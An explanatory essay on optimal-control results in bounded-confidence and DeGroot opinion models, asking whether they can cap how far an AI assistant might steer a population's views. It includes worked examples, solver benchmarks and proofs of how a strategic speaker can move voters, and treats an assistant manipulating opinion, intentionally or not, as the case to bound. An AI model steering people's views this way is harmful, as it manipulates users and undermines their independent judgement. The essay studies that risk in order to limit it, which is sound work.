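# Can optimal-control results from bounded-confidence opinion models bound how far an AI assistant could steer a population's views?

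## Opinion models, control, and the argument for a bound

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. Its deliberately simple models represent each person's opinion as a number and repeatedly apply a rule for how that number changes in response to other people's numbers, until the group agrees or splits into two or more camps. Physicists, sociologists, economists and computer scientists have built such models, often without reading each other's work. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) survey nine families of models with discrete opinions (such as for or against) and five with opinions on a continuous scale in *Opinion Dynamics*. They acknowledge that real opinion formation is far more complicated, but defend the models as a way to find general principles and the few parameters that matter most.

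In bounded-confidence models, one branch of the field, people respond only to opinions that are already close to their own. For a long time researchers used these models only to study where a group would drift if left alone. In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014) asked what is the most one speaker could do to move the others towards a target by choosing what to say. Questions of this form belong to a branch of mathematics called optimal control.

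An AI assistant that answers very many people, often with similar framing, resembles a strategic speaker in an opinion model. If we can calculate the most that any such speaker could achieve, the result may also be an upper bound on how far an assistant could shift public opinion. Testing this idea requires two update rules, a definition of a controller, and a clear understanding of what kind of limit the calculation gives.

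### Two rules for updating an opinion

An opinion here is a person's position on one question, written as a number, usually between 0 and 1. The number can represent any quantity with a lowest and a highest plausible value, after rescaling. Hegselmann and colleagues mention tax rates, minimum wages, places on a left-right spectrum and the quality of a product. Time runs in stages, and at each stage everybody looks at the current opinions and updates at once. A stage has no fixed length in real time, so it could represent an afternoon's conversation or a year.

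The older of the two rules is weighted averaging, which goes by the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person i divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, themselves included. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i puts on person j, and xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion at stage t, then

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t).

The weights stay the same at every stage. A person who puts the whole weight on themselves never moves.

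*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) illustrates the rule with three people in a row. At each stage, the two at the ends average their own opinion with the middle person's, and the middle person averages all three. If they start at 0, 0.6 and 0.9, they move to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 after one stage and to 0.4, 0.517 and 0.625 after two. Their opinions converge on about 0.514, which is 2/7 of the first person's starting opinion plus 3/7 of the second's plus 2/7 of the third's. The social psychologist John French, who published an early version of the model in 1956, was interested in these fractions as a measure of social power, meaning how much one person's starting opinion counts in the group's final one. Here the middle person has the most. DeGroot, in his 1974 version, was instead looking for a procedure by which experts with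 different probability estimates could arrive at a shared one.

In weighted-averaging models, a group always converges on a single opinion if everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and at least one person's opinion reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Real communities often do not converge. The psychologist Robert Abelson complained in 1964 that almost every model of this type produced agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a population that splits in two.

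Bounded confidence is one answer. The mathematician Ulrich Krause formulated the model in 1997. It acquired its name the year after, and it became widely known when Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, explored it at length by computer. Most people now call it the Hegselmann-Krause model. Everyone has a confidence radius, ε. At each stage person i finds all the opinions that lie no further than ε from their own, their own among them, and moves to the plain average of those. Opinions outside the radius count for nothing. In symbols, if Iᵢ(t) is the set of people within ε of person i at stage t, and |Iᵢ(t)| is how many they are,

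xᵢ(t+1) = (1 / |Iᵢ(t)|) × the sum of xⱼ(t) over all j in Iᵢ(t).

This is still averaging, but unlike in DeGroot's model, the weights depend on the opinions, so a person who drifts out of range loses all weight in a single stage. Hegselmann and Krause point out that this makes the model nonlinear and that the usual tools for weighted averaging no longer apply, which is why they relied heavily on simulation.

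### Six people who split in two

Hegselmann and colleagues work through a small example. Six people hold the opinions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the confidence radius is 0.2, so at the start each person is within range of only their immediate neighbours. The person at 0 averages 0 and 0.2 and moves to 0.1. The person at 0.2 averages 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and stays at 0.2. Repeating this averaging for everyone gives the following opinions, rounded to three decimals.

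| Stage | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.767 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.712 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 |

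Up to stage 4 the group seems to be converging. The two people in the middle have moved slightly towards each other and are only 0.16 apart. But by then the outermost person on each side has come within 0.2 of the nearer middle person for the first time. Each middle person now includes that outermost person's opinion in their average, which pulls them back towards their own side. At stage 5 the two middle people are 0.24 apart and no longer influence each other directly. At stage 6 there are two groups of three, near 0.33 and 0.67, and opinions stop changing.

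Had the six kept listening to their original neighbours throughout, as under DeGroot's rule, all of them would have ended at 0.5.

The split is typical of the model. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) collects results proved about it. The process always stops after finitely many stages, at which point any two people either agree exactly or stand more than ε apart. If a gap wider than ε opens between neighboring opinions at any stage, the people on either side never come together again. A chain of people, each within ε of the next, always ends in agreement if it has at most four people, but it may break if it has five or more.

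A small change in ε can greatly change the outcome, and a larger ε can leave opinions more divided. With a radius of 0.19, the six people would never hear each other and would keep their starting opinions. With 0.22, they split one stage sooner than with 0.2 and end further apart, near 0.31 and 0.69. Proskurnikov and Tempo ran the model for 100 people from one fixed set of starting opinions and got seven groups at ε = 0.05 but eight at 0.06, then three at 0.11 but four at 0.12. Hegselmann wrote in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023) that he and Krause had missed this in 2002, when their analysis suggested smooth transitions as ε grows. In the most extreme cases, a population that reaches consensus at one radius splits at a larger one.

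Even rounding can change the outcome. Computers usually store numbers like 0.2 only approximately. When Hegselmann and colleagues ran the six-person case with these approximations, their program incorrectly computed whether 0.4 and 0.6 lie within 0.2 of each other, which broke the example's symmetry at the first update. The values in the table were calculated with exact fractions.

### Adding a controller

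An optimal control problem has four parts. The state is a full description of the system at one moment. The control is what the decision-maker may choose at each moment. The objective scores the outcome, and the horizon is when the decision-maker must stop. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's trajectory, which an engineer might choose so that the aircraft covers a long range on little fuel. A solution is a sequence of choices that scores at least as well as every other permissible sequence.

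In an opinion model, the state is the list of everyone's current opinions, each expressed as a number. The decision-maker is an extra participant, the controller, who states one opinion (the message) at each stage. The others treat it as the sincere view of another group member. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, people include the message in their average only if it is within ε of their own opinion. The influence weight, w, is the share of a person's next opinion that comes from the message. If the message and three people, including the person themselves, are within range, then w is 1/4. Under DeGroot's rule, w is fixed, like the other weights.

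Studies differ in the objective they give the controller. Hegselmann and colleagues count how many people's opinions are inside a target interval at the end of the period, because the result of an election or a purchase depends on which option each person ends up nearest to. Estrada and colleagues describe another common choice, which sums each person's distance from the target over the whole period and adds a penalty for the controller's effort, weighted by a parameter. The best strategy for one objective may not be the best for the other. Calling the problem "control" also implies that only one participant is acting strategically. With two or more, each has to anticipate the others, and the problem becomes a game.

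This example uses the same six people. The target is the interval from 0.44 to 0.56, the horizon is seven stages, and the controller can either state an opinion or keep silent at each stage. Hegselmann and colleagues require a message at every stage, but allowing silence makes the arithmetic easier. With no controller, the score is zero because the groups end near 0.33 and 0.67, outside the target.

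The obvious strategy, repeating 0.5 at every stage, scores only two. At the first stage, the message draws the two middle people to 0.425 and 0.575. Each is then 0.225 from the next person out, which is beyond the radius, so the chain breaks in two places. By stage 2 there are three pairs, at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, and repeating 0.5 will never reach the outer four people.

A second controller says nothing for the first four updates and then states 0.5. At stage 4, the two middle people are about to move out of each other's range, but the message keeps them 0.194 apart, just close enough to stay in contact. By the next stage, the outer people are close enough to 0.5 to hear the message too, and at stage 7 all six opinions are between 0.45 and 0.55. This controller sends three messages, with the same content as the first controller's seven.

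### What kind of limit a calculation gives

Each of those strategies gives only a lower limit on the best possible score. Repeating 0.5 from the start achieves a score of two, so the maximum is at least two, but someone who stopped there might have taken two for the maximum. An upper limit is a score that no possible strategy can exceed. Establishing one requires a proof, because there are infinitely many sequences of messages and they can't all be tried.

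The toy problem has six people, so no score can exceed six, and the second strategy achieves six, so that is the exact maximum. With a horizon of one stage, the maximum is one. The person at 0.4 averages 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and perhaps the message, and reaches 0.44 only if the message is 0.56 or higher. The person at 0.6 comes down to 0.56 only if the message is 0.44 or lower, so no single message can move both. The other four are too far out to reach the range from 0.44 to 0.56 in one stage, whatever the message. A message of 0.6 achieves the score of one, and no message can do better because the argument covers every possible message.

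For bigger groups and longer horizons, nobody can do this by hand, so Hegselmann and colleagues set up two optimisation problems for a computer. The first excludes every course of events in which two people end up just outside each other's radius, where rounding might cause errors, so some real strategy achieves whatever score it finds. The second lets the solver treat two people at a borderline distance as in or out of range, whichever helps the controller, so no real strategy can beat its optimum. If the two scores match, they are the exact answer; otherwise, the true optimum lies between them. In the eleven-voter benchmark the researchers used, the scores match for some horizons but not others.

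A second distinction, independent of the first, is between reach limits and speed limits. A reach limit caps how far opinions can move however long the controller has, while a speed limit caps how far they can move in a given number of stages. In the toy problem, the one-stage result is a speed limit of at most one person in a single stage. There is no meaningful reach limit, since seven stages are enough for everybody. A reach limit would still hold in fifty years, but a speed limit protects people only for as long as the stages take, and the model does not specify how long that is.

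Hegselmann and colleagues prove that in both models, under fairly mild conditions, a controller with enough stages can bring everyone to the target or arbitrarily close to it. When those conditions hold, any protection has to come from a limit on how fast the controller can move opinions.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for using such results as a ceiling on an AI assistant's influence has four premises.

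1. People update their opinions roughly as the people in the model do. When they hear a view close to their own they move part of the way towards it, and when they hear one beyond their confidence radius they stay where they are.
2. What an assistant does is something the control problem allows for. Its answers correspond to messages that the controller could have chosen, with no more influence per message than the controller has, and they reach people in a way that the model permits.
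3. The computed optimum is a true upper limit. It is the score that no permissible strategy can beat, as opposed to the best score that anyone has found so far.
4. Researchers can measure the model's parameters in a real population. These include the confidence radius ε, the influence weight w, and the real time that corresponds to one stage. In some models they also include stubbornness, λ, the weight a person keeps on their original opinion at every stage.

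Therefore no assistant could steer people further than the computed optimum.

The argument is attractive because an upper limit over all strategies requires no forecast of how clever the assistant will be or what whoever sets its behaviour will want. The optimum is by definition what a perfect strategist would achieve. Most estimates of how much an AI system might sway people start from what present systems do, so a better system can prove them wrong. The limit also applies to an assistant that intends nothing, because if its answers happen to lean one way, that sequence of answers is one of the strategies the optimum covers.

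The first premise extends the result from the people in the model to real people. The second concerns the speaker. In Hegselmann and colleagues' version of the control problem, the controller sends everyone the same opinion at each stage, whereas an assistant holds many conversations at once and could in principle give each person a different message. The third is a matter of mathematics and computation. The fourth converts the model's stages and radii into months and percentage points. Without it, the conclusion could still be true, but nobody could put a number on it.

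## The campaign problem: the best one strategic speaker can do

The third premise requires an optimum that someone has computed. Hegselmann and colleagues (2015) tried to compute one for eleven voters and a single speaker, and partly succeeded.

They call their task the campaign problem. A controller has N stages before a vote or a purchase and states one opinion at each. Nothing obliges the controller to be sincere or consistent, and messages cost nothing. Write x₀(t) for the message at stage t, xᵢ(t) for the opinion of voter i, and ℓ and r for the two ends of the target interval. The controller chooses x₀(0), x₀(1), …, x₀(N−1), each between 0 and 1, so as to

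maximise the number of voters i with ℓ ≤ xᵢ(N) ≤ r,

where opinions follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule and the message counts as one more opinion for everyone within ε of it.

Only stage N counts. A voter who passes through the target and has left it by the end scores nothing.

The options on offer determine the controller's target. Suppose the options are at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and each voter picks the nearest. A controller campaigning for 1/2 then needs voters' opinions to fall between 0.375 and 0.625, the midpoints between 1/2 and its two rivals.

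### Eleven voters, ten stages

The benchmark case uses these options. Eleven voters start at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the confidence radius is 0.15, and the horizon runs up to ten stages. Hegselmann and colleagues picked these numbers in a research seminar because they came to mind first. They expected to solve the case quickly and move on to larger ones, but found it much harder than it looked.

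The voters at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 start inside the target and stay there at every stage even with no controller, while the electorate splits into groups of four, three and four near 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The controller therefore gets three votes without sending any message, and repeating 0.5 at every stage gets the same three. No message can add a fourth in a single stage, because the next voter out, at 0.3, averages 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and a message of at most 0.45. That moves the voter to 0.3375 at most, which is still outside the target.

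For longer horizons the study gives these limits.

| Stages | Voters won by the best control found | Voters no control can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 to 9 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |

This result usefully limits how fast the controller can win votes only up to six stages, within which the controller can at most double the three votes that were there anyway. By ten stages, the controller can win all 11 voters. For seven, eight and nine stages, the calculation only places the optimum between 8 and 11 votes, so it doesn't rule out the controller winning the whole electorate before the tenth stage.

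The study by Hegselmann and colleagues gives two different figures for four stages. In both the preprint and the published version, the summary table has 5 in both columns, but the detailed results further on give 6 as both the lower and the upper limit. The published version also prints a control that wins 6, with the messages 0.349999, 0.387499, 0.550001 and 0.612999. Anyone can check it by applying the update rule four times to the evenly spaced starting opinions. The table gives the opinions of voters 1 to 11 after each stage.

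| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.237 | 0.312 | 0.387 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.129 | 0.285 | 0.331 | 0.365 | 0.469 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.327 | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.463 | 0.580 | 0.672 | 0.826 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.451 | 0.582 | 0.622 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

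Voters 3 to 8 finish inside the target, so the correct count is six. The 5 was probably carried over from one of the study's search methods, which found only five at this horizon.

### How a solver closes in from both sides

The controller in the ten-stage problem chooses only ten numbers, but each can take infinitely many values, so Hegselmann and colleagues rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme. In such a programme, the quantity to maximise and the constraints use only weighted sums of variables, and some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Commercial software handles problems of this form, and when it finishes, its answer is the best possible, up to the software's numerical accuracy.

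The bounded-confidence model isn't linear as it stands, because the opinions themselves determine who counts in a voter's average. The remedy is to add yes-or-no variables that record who is within range of whom at each stage. Once these variables are all set, each new opinion is an average with known weights, and the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve.

The problem is hard because there are so many ways to fill in the yes-or-no answers. A solver first allows fractional answers, such as 0.4 of a yes. This makes the problem easy again and gives a score at least as high as the true optimum, because every yes-or-no solution is still allowed. The solver then takes one variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and solves both. It keeps splitting, and it drops any branch whose score is no better than that of a yes-or-no solution it has already found. The highest score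 among the remaining branches is an upper limit on the optimum, and the best yes-or-no solution found so far is a lower limit. The solver stops when the two limits are equal, since that solution is then optimal.

The study's lower-limit and upper-limit models differ only in how they treat pairs of voters whose distance apart is within 0.00001 of the 0.15 cutoff for influence. The lower-limit model excludes any solution in which two voters are between 0.15 and 0.15001 apart. The upper-limit model lets the solver choose whether a pair between 0.14999 and 0.15 apart is in range, and its choices can be inconsistent. In one of its ten-stage solutions, two voters with identical opinions move apart, which can't happen under the real rule. A controller couldn't use that solution, but the upper limit still holds.

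The whole-number part of each score counts the voters won, and the decimal part only ranks controls that win equally many. With four stages, the lower-limit model gives 6.653 and the upper-limit model gives 6.657, so the best possible result is exactly six voters.

From seven stages on, the upper limit never falls below the trivial answer of all eleven voters. The reason can be seen in the records of MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer problems that software makers use to compare solvers, which includes several of these models. When fractional answers are allowed, the four-stage model, *rocII-4-11*, scores 11.94, which corresponds to all eleven voters, although the true answer is six. The score is 11.96 for seven stages (*rocII-7-11*) and 11.97 for nine (*rocII-9-11*). With fractions, each stage's opinions constrain the next so weakly that every voter can reach the target. The upper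 limit therefore starts at all eleven, and the solver can lower it only by splitting the problem into cases.

Each extra stage adds 2,255 yes-or-no variables to the better of the study's two formulations. On the faster of the researchers' machines, the upper-limit model took 44 minutes for five stages and almost 33 hours for six. At that rate of growth, seven stages would have taken about two months. Jörg Rambau, one of the five researchers, suggested a deeper reason for the long solving times in a note that MIPLIB keeps with the models. The only real decisions are the messages, one continuous number per stage. They determine all the yes-or-no variables, but the solver can split only on those variables.

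### The open cases since 2015

Solvers and computers have improved a good deal since then, but the gap remains. MIPLIB classifies a problem as easy if standard software on a desktop computer solves it within an hour, and as open if nobody has reported solving it. The five-stage model, *rocII-5-11* in MIPLIB, is now easy, and its optimum is again six voters. The eight-stage model, *rocII-8-11*, is open. Its best solution in MIPLIB, from December 2019, wins eight voters, the same number as in 2015.

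For ten stages, the best solution to MIPLIB's *rocII-10-11* wins all eleven voters, and the improvements of 2023 and 2024 changed only the decimals of the objective value. MIPLIB also classes this model as open, but only the tie-break is unresolved. The library's 2010 edition lists the seven- and nine-stage models as open, and its change log records no solution to either. A later log records better controls for eight and ten stages, but no proof that any of them is the best.

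A proof for the eight-stage entry might not be enough. The library's four-stage optimum, 6.653, matches the lower-limit model, so the other entries are probably lower-limit models too. To get a ceiling, someone would still have to solve the upper-limit version.

### The same problem under DeGroot's rule

Under weighted averaging the weights never change, so the update rule is already linear, and the only yes-or-no variables left are whether each voter finishes inside the target. Hegselmann and colleagues solved this version of the benchmark in seconds for every horizon. With equal weights, the optimum is eleven voters inside the target even after one stage. The controller has little effect on this result, because everyone moves straight to a common average near 0.5.

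The benchmark makes the DeGroot controller look too effective, because its target happens to lie where the group is heading anyway. The researchers also drew five random electorates of eleven voters, each with its own starting opinions, target and confidence radius. Solving the DeGroot version never took more than 0.02 seconds. In three of the five electorates, the best possible DeGroot control won no voters at any horizon up to ten stages. Under bounded confidence, a controller could always win at least two voters in those same electorates, and in one of them it could win nine voters in nine stages.

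So neither rule is the cautious choice for computing a ceiling. In the benchmark, a ceiling computed under DeGroot also covers bounded confidence, because the DeGroot figure is always at least as high. But in those three random electorates, the DeGroot ceiling would have been zero, which a controller exceeds under bounded confidence. The first premise, that people update by the model's rule, therefore has to hold for the particular rule used in the calculation.

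In one of the random electorates, the best score is five voters in two stages, three in three stages and seven in four. Other voters' influence can pull people back out of the target, and no message prevents it in time. The researchers treat three as the true maximum for three stages, but they ran only the lower-limit model on these cases. That model leaves out near-ties, so the true maximum could be higher. If they are right, a ceiling computed for one date doesn't cover earlier dates. Bounding a controller who can choose when to stop, or an assistant that is still answering questions when the vote comes, would then require a ceiling for every horizon up to the last.

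### How far ordinary search falls short

The lower limits in the benchmark table come from solvers and from search, and the search results show how easy it is to underestimate the maximum. A genetic algorithm starts from random strategies, then repeatedly keeps the better ones, recombines them and mutates them. Hegselmann and colleagues ran one on the ten-stage benchmark with 500 strategies for 250 rounds. It won at most nine voters, and reached nine only after careful tuning. They also tried a controller who plans a few stages ahead, sends the first message of the plan, and then plans again. This controller won six voters when planning three stages ahead and eight when planning four or five ahead.

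With 24 hours instead of one, the solver found a control in the lower-limit model that wins all eleven voters. A much cruder method found one too. It considers only the middle of the target and the messages that pull some voter towards that middle as hard as possible. That leaves twelve options per stage and about 62 billion sequences over ten stages, few enough for a computer to check in principle. The researchers could find no pattern in the winning sequence or in the best controls for other horizons. In general, a best control for ten stages is not a continuation of a best control for nine.

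Someone who had run only the genetic algorithm might have taken nine for the maximum, because a large, well-tuned search had levelled off there. Any estimate of influence based on the strategies somebody has tried may be too low for the same reason. Here the search fell short by two voters out of eleven, even though the searchers knew the rule exactly and could test a strategy in a fraction of a second.

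### Rounding errors and imperfect knowledge

Early in the project, the researchers used ordinary computer arithmetic and found a control that appeared to win ten voters in ten stages. When they recalculated it with exact fractions, it won four. As in the six-person example, rounding errors had changed who was in range of whom.

The four-stage control in the table above is very sensitive to the confidence radius. After the first stage, voters 3 and 5 are exactly 0.15 apart, as are voters 9 and 11, so each pair is only just in range. Lowering the radius from 0.15 to 0.1499995 breaks contact within both pairs. The same four messages then win three voters instead of six, which is no more than the speaker would have won by staying silent.

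Hegselmann and colleagues note that exact ties have probability zero when starting opinions are random, so simulations from random starts are much safer than those from evenly spaced ones. They found no published result on the model that was an artefact of rounding. Under DeGroot's rule the problem doesn't arise, since small errors stay small. But random starts give less protection when the population is controlled, because an optimising controller creates borderline cases on purpose. A message pulls hardest from the edge of a voter's confidence radius, so the early messages in the optimal solutions sit exactly ε away from some voter. In the four-stage control, the first message is inside voter 3's radius by only a millionth.

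The researchers remark in passing that an error "by observation" does the same damage as an error in computation. Their controller knows every voter's opinion, the confidence radius, the rule and the final date exactly. Nobody running a real campaign knows any of this to six decimal places, and a survey that uses a seven-point scale doesn't measure opinions to even one decimal place. A control calculated from such data would behave more like the one that was predicted to win ten voters but won only four.

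The optimum is still an upper bound when the speaker misjudges everyone's opinions, because that speaker still sends some sequence of messages and the optimum covers all sequences. The speaker's ignorance only makes the bound loose, perhaps very loose.

An error in the fifth or sixth decimal can also ruin a strategy without changing the maximum number of voters the controller can win. This is because the upper-limit model already lets the solver resolve every near-tie in the controller's favour, and with four stages it still gets at most six voters.

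Larger errors in the starting opinions or the radius cause more trouble for whoever computes the ceiling than for the controller. If these inputs are wrong by several hundredths, the result is a ceiling for a different population. Across the five random electorates, the best four-stage score ranged from two voters to seven. Letting the solver also choose the starting opinions, within the survey's margin of error, would give a valid ceiling for the worst case. But it would add freedom to a problem where the upper limit already stays at "everyone" from seven stages on.

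### Whether to publish such results

Hegselmann and colleagues raise the objection that research on optimal opinion control might help people who want to manipulate the public. They answer that their controller can only state opinions openly, and that good causes need campaigns too. Their example is measles vaccination, where public health agencies have to decide which doubters to address and in what order. They also say that "control" is just the usual term in this branch of mathematics.

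They concede that their controller ignores the truth and says whatever works, though they suggest "a perfect diplomat" as a kinder description. One could require every message to stay close to what the controller believes, but any rule short of complete candour still leaves an optimisation problem. They also grant that their results could be misused. But professional disinformation agencies exist and presumably learn, so they argue that the public should know what an optimal campaign can achieve, both to serve good purposes and to protect against bad ones.

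Their first answer is weaker than it looks, because the controller's power depends on voters in the model mistakenly taking every message for a sincere opinion. The study still seems to pose little danger, since its best strategies follow no pattern that would carry over to another case, and they fail when the data are slightly off. Using it for protection would require upper limits on the controller's influence, which the study could supply only up to six stages.

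### From eleven voters to millions

The study leaves open, among other questions, what a controller could do with "really many voters (like 1000)". Its method does not scale to that many, because the solver has to determine at every stage whether each pair of voters is in range. Eleven voters form 55 pairs, a thousand form about 500,000, and a million form about 500 billion.

The message's influence also depends on the size of the population. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the message counts as one opinion among all those in range. In the benchmark, a voter near the middle who hears the first message gives it an influence weight of 1/4. If a million voters were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the same radius, that voter would have some 300,000 others in range, and the weight would fall to about 1/300,000. A ceiling computed that way would be low, but we would learn little from it about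 an assistant that talks with each person separately and at length. Anyone who wants a ceiling for millions of people has to set the influence weight on other grounds, which the campaign problem does not require.

Even for large populations, it is possible to prove limits on a speaker's influence without finding the exact optimum. Kurz (2018), in *Optimal control of the convergence time in the Hegselmann–Krause dynamics*, studied how much a strategic speaker can shorten the time until opinions stop changing. Kurz found some electorates in which one speaker speeds this up considerably and others in which the speaker can do very little. In one electorate of the second kind, two large groups are 4/3 of a confidence radius apart, with a small group halfway between them. With 6,400 voters in each large group and 80 in the middle, neither large group moves by more than an eighth of a radius in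 the first ten stages, whatever the speaker says. That is less than 0.02 on the benchmark's scale. The proof takes a few lines of inequalities, needs no solver, and also holds for larger electorates of the same shape.

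## What has been proved about distance and speed

Kurz's two large groups hardly move in ten stages, but that proof doesn't rule out a speaker moving them in ten thousand. Hegselmann and colleagues use two short lemmas, one for each update rule, to show that enough stages will bring everyone to the target or arbitrarily close to it. The lemmas don't require a solver, and they also give a sufficient number of stages, which depends mostly on how much each message counts.

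### Bringing every voter to the target

The lemma for bounded confidence covers any number of voters, n, provided that their starting opinions and the target all lie between ε and 1 − ε. One controller can then get all n voters into the target within

(2n + 1)/ε + 2

stages. The proof constructs a suitable sequence of messages, which gathers the voters at one opinion and then moves them together.

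To gather the voters, the controller states an opinion exactly ε above the lowest voter's for as long as the lowest and highest voters are more than ε apart. The lowest voter averages this message with the opinions of at most n − 1 voters, themselves included, because the highest voter is out of range. The message is ε above the lowest voter's opinion and none of the other opinions is below it, so the lowest voter rises by at least ε/n. The highest voter hears nothing above their own opinion and can't rise. Voters never overtake one another under this rule, so the gap between the lowest and highest opinions shrinks by at least ε/n per stage. The gap starts at 1 − 2ε or less, so it falls to ε or less within n/ε stages. The controller then states an opinion halfway between the lowest and highest. Every voter is in range of this message and of every other voter, so they all average the same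 numbers and arrive at the same opinion.

If that opinion is below the target, the controller now states an opinion ε above the group's. Averaging this with the n equal opinions raises the whole group by ε/(n + 1). After at most (n + 1)/ε stages, the edge of the target is less than one step away, and the group reaches it exactly when the controller states an opinion suitably less than ε above the group's. (The printed proof has (n + 1)ε stages, evidently a slip, since only (n + 1)/ε gives the right total.) The controller can keep the group there by repeating the group's opinion.

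So in this model there is no limit to how far the controller can move people's views. People ignore views outside their confidence radius, but the controller can keep shifting their opinions by staying one radius ahead of them.

The restriction to opinions between ε and 1 − ε matters near the ends of the scale, where the controller cannot place a message a full radius ahead of the voter. Hegselmann and colleagues give the example of a single voter at 0.5 with a radius of 0.5 and a target range from 0 to some small number. Repeating the strongest message, 0, moves the voter to 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625. A narrower target range takes longer to reach, and the voter never reaches 0.

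A controller can still bring people to agreement after they have split into separate groups. The six people in the earlier example, with a radius of 0.2, ended in two groups of three at 0.334 and 0.666. A message of 0.5 is within the radius of both groups, at a distance of 0.166, and moves them to 0.375 and 0.625. A second message of 0.5 moves them to 0.407 and 0.593. The groups are now within 0.2 of each other, and a third message brings all six people to 0.5.

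Kurz notes that one strategic speaker can bring any set of starting opinions to agreement in finitely many stages. But the speaker can never separate two voters once they hold exactly the same opinion, because they hear the same people and the same message and so move together from then on.

The lemma's formula is a guarantee for the controller, and it would be a mistake to read it as protection for the voters. For the eleven-voter benchmark it gives 155 stages, yet a known control wins all eleven voters in ten. (The outermost voters in the benchmark start at 0 and 1, outside the lemma's range, but the same construction works for them.)

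Under DeGroot's rule the controller can simply repeat the target opinion, p, at every stage. Let ω be the smallest weight that anyone gives to the message, and suppose that nobody is further than D from p. At least a share ω of each person's next opinion is p itself, and the rest comes from opinions no further than D away. So after one stage nobody is further than (1 − ω)D from p. Distances on the scale are at most 1 to begin with, which makes them at most (1 − ω)ᵗ after t stages. Everyone is therefore within δ of p after at most

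log δ / log(1 − ω)

stages, rounded up. With ω = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 29 stages. If the message counts as one opinion among n + 1, it is 35 stages for eleven voters and about three million for a million voters.

This lemma requires everyone to give the message some weight. It also assumes that people have no lasting attachment to their initial opinions, since such attachment limits how far the message can move them.

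### A speed limit for people who agree

The last part of the bounded-confidence proof also yields a speed limit, for a population that already agrees. Let all n people hold the opinion x. A message m that is more than ε away has no effect. Any other message moves everyone to

(n·x + m)/(n + 1) = x + (m − x)/(n + 1).

Since m is at most ε away from x, nobody moves by more than ε/(n + 1). They all still agree afterwards, so the same bound applies at every later stage. No controller can therefore move this group further than T·ε/(n + 1) in T stages. Away from the ends of the scale, a controller reaches this limit by always staying ε ahead of the group.

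The n + 1 comes from counting the message as one more opinion. If the message instead has an influence weight w, everyone moves to (1 − w)x + w·m, and the limit becomes wε per stage. Moving a united population by a distance d then takes d/(wε) stages, rounded up. The table below gives results for a move of 0.3 with ε = 0.15.

| How much the message counts | Largest move per stage | Stages needed |
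|---|---|---|
| As one opinion beside 11 voters | 0.0125 | 24 |
| As one opinion beside 1,000,000 voters | 0.00000015 | about 2,000,000 |
| w = 0.01, for any number of voters | 0.0015 | 200 |
| w = 0.1, for any number of voters | 0.015 | 20 |
| w = 0.5, for any number of voters | 0.075 | 4 |

If a stage is a day, the million voters are safe for about 5,500 years when the message counts as one opinion among theirs, and for less than three weeks when it has a weight of 0.1. The people, the radius and the distance are the same in both cases, so the limit depends on the assumed weight, and the mathematics does not determine which weight is right. The Hegselmann-Krause rule provides a weight, but that weight shrinks as the population grows, so it is a poor guide to an assistant that talks with each person separately.

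A controller can also gain weight by using more voices. If m speakers all state the same opinion to n voters who agree, their joint weight is m/(n + m). Kurz proves that nine strategic speakers per voter can make any electorate settle within two stages. If the number of speakers grows only like the square root of the number of voters, no fixed number of stages is enough for every electorate. These results concern how soon opinions stop changing, not where they end up, and they allow opinions to spread out along an unlimited line. But they point the same way as the table, because the effect depends on the number of speakers relative to the number of voters.

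The confidence radius slows the controller down. With a united population at 0.5, a target of 0.8 and a weight of 0.1, the controller needs nine stages under DeGroot's rule, where it can state 1 at every stage. It needs 20 stages with a radius of 0.15 and 60 with a radius of 0.05. This difference is small compared with the factor of 100,000 between the two weights in the comparison of 5,500 years with three weeks.

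### Why the limit fails for a divided population

In a divided population, a small push can change who hears whom, and other people's influence then causes most of the shift in views. The bound of wε per stage is therefore not a speed limit for everyone.

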